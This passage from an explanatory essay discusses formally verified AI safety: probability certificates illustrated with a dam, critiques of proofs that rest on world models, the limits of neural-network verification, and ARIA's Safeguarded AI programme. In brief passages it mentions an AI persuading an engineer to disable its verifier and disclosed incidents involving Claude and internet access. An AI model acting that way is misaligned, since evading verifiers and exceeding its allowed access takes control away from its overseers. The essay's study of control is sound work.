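which is the same as the present score. If the probability is lower, the expected score falls. Since the score at the top is 1, the martingale argument that Jacob Steinhardt had suggested for self-modifying AI limits the probability of reaching the top to the starting score, however long the alert lasts. That score is (1/4)^10, or about 0.00000095, which is just under one in a million. The score serves as the certificate, and a checker only needs to confirm what happens to it in a single hour.

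The dam's owners would need about three million alerts without a flood to establish the same limit by experience alone. The 20% figure is much easier to support, and a few thousand hours of records might be enough if the true figure is a little lower. The proof thus turns evidence about common events into a conclusion about a very rare one, which testing the whole system could not practically do.

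However, the conclusion depends heavily on the model. If the true probability of a rise is 30%, the same calculation gives a limit of only about one in 4,800. The condition "whatever happened before" matters even more, because wet hours tend to come together. In a storm that makes a rise 90% likely in each of ten hours, the water has a 35% chance of rising in all ten and reaching the top, even though the theorem is still true of the modelled dam.

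This is a different kind of proof from the one that Yudkowsky asked for in 2005:

| | The 2005 proposal | Guaranteed Safe AI |
|---|---|---|
| What the proof shows | Every successor tries to pursue the original goal | The AI's outputs keep the modelled world within set limits |
| What people must define exactly | The goal | The limits, and every part of the world that bears on them |
| What the proof assumes | The chip works as designed | The chip works as designed, and the world model is right |
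| What happens when the AI rewrites itself | The AI must prove that its successor keeps the goal | The same verifier checks the new version |

The dam's AI could have any goals, as long as it affects the world only through the gates and the verifier keeps control of them. Nobody has to define what it means for a program to "try" to be Friendly. The Löbian obstacle does not arise, just as it does not for the dam's fixed update checker.

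But this theorem includes the premises about the world that Yudkowsky left out of his, so someone has to write them down. The model must include every route by which the AI could do harm. A model of only water and gates leaves out the possibility that the AI persuades an engineer to switch off the verifier. A proof that assumed Claude had no internet access would have been worthless in the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026.

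### Dickson's objections and Omohundro's replies

Andrew Dickson criticised these plans in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), and Omohundro replied in the discussion that followed. Dickson first argued that proofs are about symbols. They give certainty about a program because a program is a system of exact rules, but nobody has a complete set of such rules for physics, chemistry or biology. A proof about an AI's effects can therefore be no more reliable than the approximate model of the world it depends on.

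Omohundro accepted that nobody can prevent every physical failure. He wanted engineers to put reliable limits on the probability of failure and to design systems so that failures do little damage and are hard for attackers to exploit. Engineers already do this with rough models and safety margins. A digital chip is a physical object designed to behave almost exactly like a set of logical rules.

This answer works better for a chip than for a valley. Before the 1963 disaster at Italy's Vajont dam, engineers knew that the mountainside above the reservoir was moving. Their tests on a scale model suggested that a landslide would be harmless if the water stayed below 700 metres above sea level. The water was at about that level when the slope collapsed, much faster than in the tests, and sent a wave over the dam that killed about 2,000 people. The dam itself stayed standing. A proof based on the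 same model would have certified the same water level as safe.

Dickson's next objection was that the worst threats from AI are too complicated to model. Proving that a new strand of DNA is harmless would require predicting what it does in living cells, in human bodies and in a population. Tegmark and Omohundro's approach suggests an easier proof. If every machine that makes DNA is built to accept only sequences from an approved list, engineers can prove that the machine follows the list without modelling any bodies. People would still have to use ordinary biology to decide which sequences belong on the list. The idea works where a dangerous act requires equipment that somebody controls. It offers little protection against an AI that does harm by persuading people, because nobody can draw up a list of safe conversations.

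Dickson argued that even with a perfect model, a proof about the future needs accurate data about the present, and that no one can measure a city or a human body in enough detail. A proof can often avoid needing such detail. In the dam example, it needs only the water level and a limit on how fast it can rise, not the position of each drop. Tegmark and Omohundro also proposed hardware that detects tampering, so that a machine would stop working if its condition no longer matched the proof's assumptions. Limits like the one in the dam example are easier to find for systems that people have designed to be simple than for anything outside them.

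Dickson also doubted that AI would help with any of this before it was too late. The work on Signal's code shows that he was too pessimistic about software proofs. But he was mainly concerned with models of the physical world, where a proof checker can't catch the AI's mistakes. If an AI suggests that water rises in at most 20% of hours, Lean can check what follows from that figure, but someone has to check the figure itself against the river.

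He concluded that people should not trust a claim of proven safety without a thorough inspection of the physical system, because a valid certificate can belong to a different machine. Ammann, who helped write *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, similarly writes in her 2026 plan that people who did not produce a proof need good reason to believe it applies to the system in front of them. She also recommends checking during use whether new observations fit the world model. In the dam example, an alarm could sound if the water rose in more than 20% of recent hours. Such an alarm would make the guarantee safer to rely on, but it would have come too late at Vajont, where the wave arrived within minutes.

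### What people can prove about neural networks

The verifier in the dam example has to prove that the AI keeps the gates at least half open during an alert. If the AI is a neural network, the verifier can do this by calculating limits on the network's output for a whole range of inputs. Suppose the opening is 0.6 + a − b, where a and b are the outputs of two neurons, and both equal x, a number between 0 and 0.2 that depends on the water level. The opening is then always 0.6. But a verifier that tracks only each neuron's range treats a and b as if they could vary separately between 0 and 0.2, so it calculates that the opening could be as low as 0.4 and can't approve the network.

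The verifier can get a tighter bound by splitting the range of x. If x is between 0 and 0.1, the opening is at least 0.6 + 0 − 0.1 = 0.5. If x is between 0.1 and 0.2, it is at least 0.6 + 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.5. This proves that the gates are always at least half open. The verifier is sound at every stage, but it may need a huge number of splits to prove that a safe network is safe, because the errors in its estimates grow from one layer of neurons to the next.

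Another method splits a proof into cases according to which neurons are on or off. With 300 neurons there are 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex, a program that avoids examining most of them. They used it on networks of this size from an experimental collision-avoidance system for aircraft and proved, for example, that if another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching, a network never classifies the way as clear. Unlike a test flight, the proof covers every combination of distances, angles and speeds within the stated limits.

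Verifiers have since handled much larger networks. The benchmarks in the 2025 edition of an annual verifier competition included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters (the numbers set by training). The largest language models have thousands of times as many. The verifiers also checked only a very limited property, that tiny changes to a particular photograph do not change the network's answer. Such a proof covers an enormous number of slightly altered versions of that photograph, but no photographs of a different scene.

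A few researchers have tried to shorten proofs by first working out how a network does its task, much as Tegmark and Omohundro suggested. Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who later took part in Anthropic's verification project, tried this with colleagues on small transformers, the type of network behind language models. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) proves lower limits on how often 151 of these networks correctly pick the largest of a few numbers. The better the researchers understood a network, the shorter the proofs they could find. However, small errors from their incomplete understanding added up, which they saw as a serious obstacle for larger networks.

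Their main task had fewer than 17 million possible inputs, so a computer could have tried them all, which is infeasible for a language model. The successful proofs all concern properties that can be defined in terms of inputs and outputs, such as which photographs should get the same label, but nobody has defined "this model does not want to deceive its users" in a comparable way.

Certificates may extend these methods to larger systems. Ammann thinks it may be impractical to prove directly that a neural network keeps a power grid stable, and suggests training another network to find a score like the one in the dam example. Checking such a score is much easier than finding it, but the result would still apply only to the grid in the world model.

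### ARIA changes direction

The UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) took up the plan on a larger scale. *Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023) proposed combining scientific world models with mathematical proofs. Dalrymple became director of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme, which started work in mid-2024 with £59 million. An early summary of the programme said that current safety techniques "can’t be relied upon empirically to ensure safety". The Singularity Institute had made the same complaint about testing.

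ARIA originally planned for AI to do valuable work in the physical world while controlled by a "gatekeeper", a system that lets an AI act only with a proof that the action is safe. It hoped that successful demonstrations would persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only with a gatekeeper. One part of the programme was to develop the languages and software for writing models and proofs, another was to train AI to use them, and a third was to try out the results.

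In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme about training AI. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably soon have the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the training work to the software tools. It then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Ammann replaced him as director.

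In her plan of May 2026, Ammann gives another reason for the change. An international agreement to put powerful AI behind gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. ARIA wrote that events had disproved its hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper protects people only from the AI behind it. Any safety method that developers are free to ignore has this weakness, and it would apply to Yudkowsky's proof as well.

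The programme's results so far are mainly mathematical theory and tools. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists more than a dozen theory teams, one of which is working on certificates like the score for the dam. ARIA also describes a team that interviewed more than 80 people who work in medicine supply, modelled the supply chain mathematically, and identified where proofs might help. That team is now building and testing systems with companies. This shows some demand for the method, but it is a long way from certifying an AI that acts in the world.

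In August 2026 ARIA reorganised its research and moved the programme into a broader area called Trust Everything, Everywhere. The old area's remit continues in full, and no active funding was affected. The earlier decisions about training and physical systems had already changed what the programme was trying to show.

ARIA's programme now runs until the end of 2027. Its newest work is a group of eight cybersecurity projects that share £22 million and cover subjects including the code in millions of Android devices. In its call for proposals, ARIA (2026) argued that verified software would leave attackers fewer ways in, though it can't stop every attack. One aim of the projects is to contain AI agents. For that purpose, the proof would cover the software around the agent, and the agent's goals could remain unknown.
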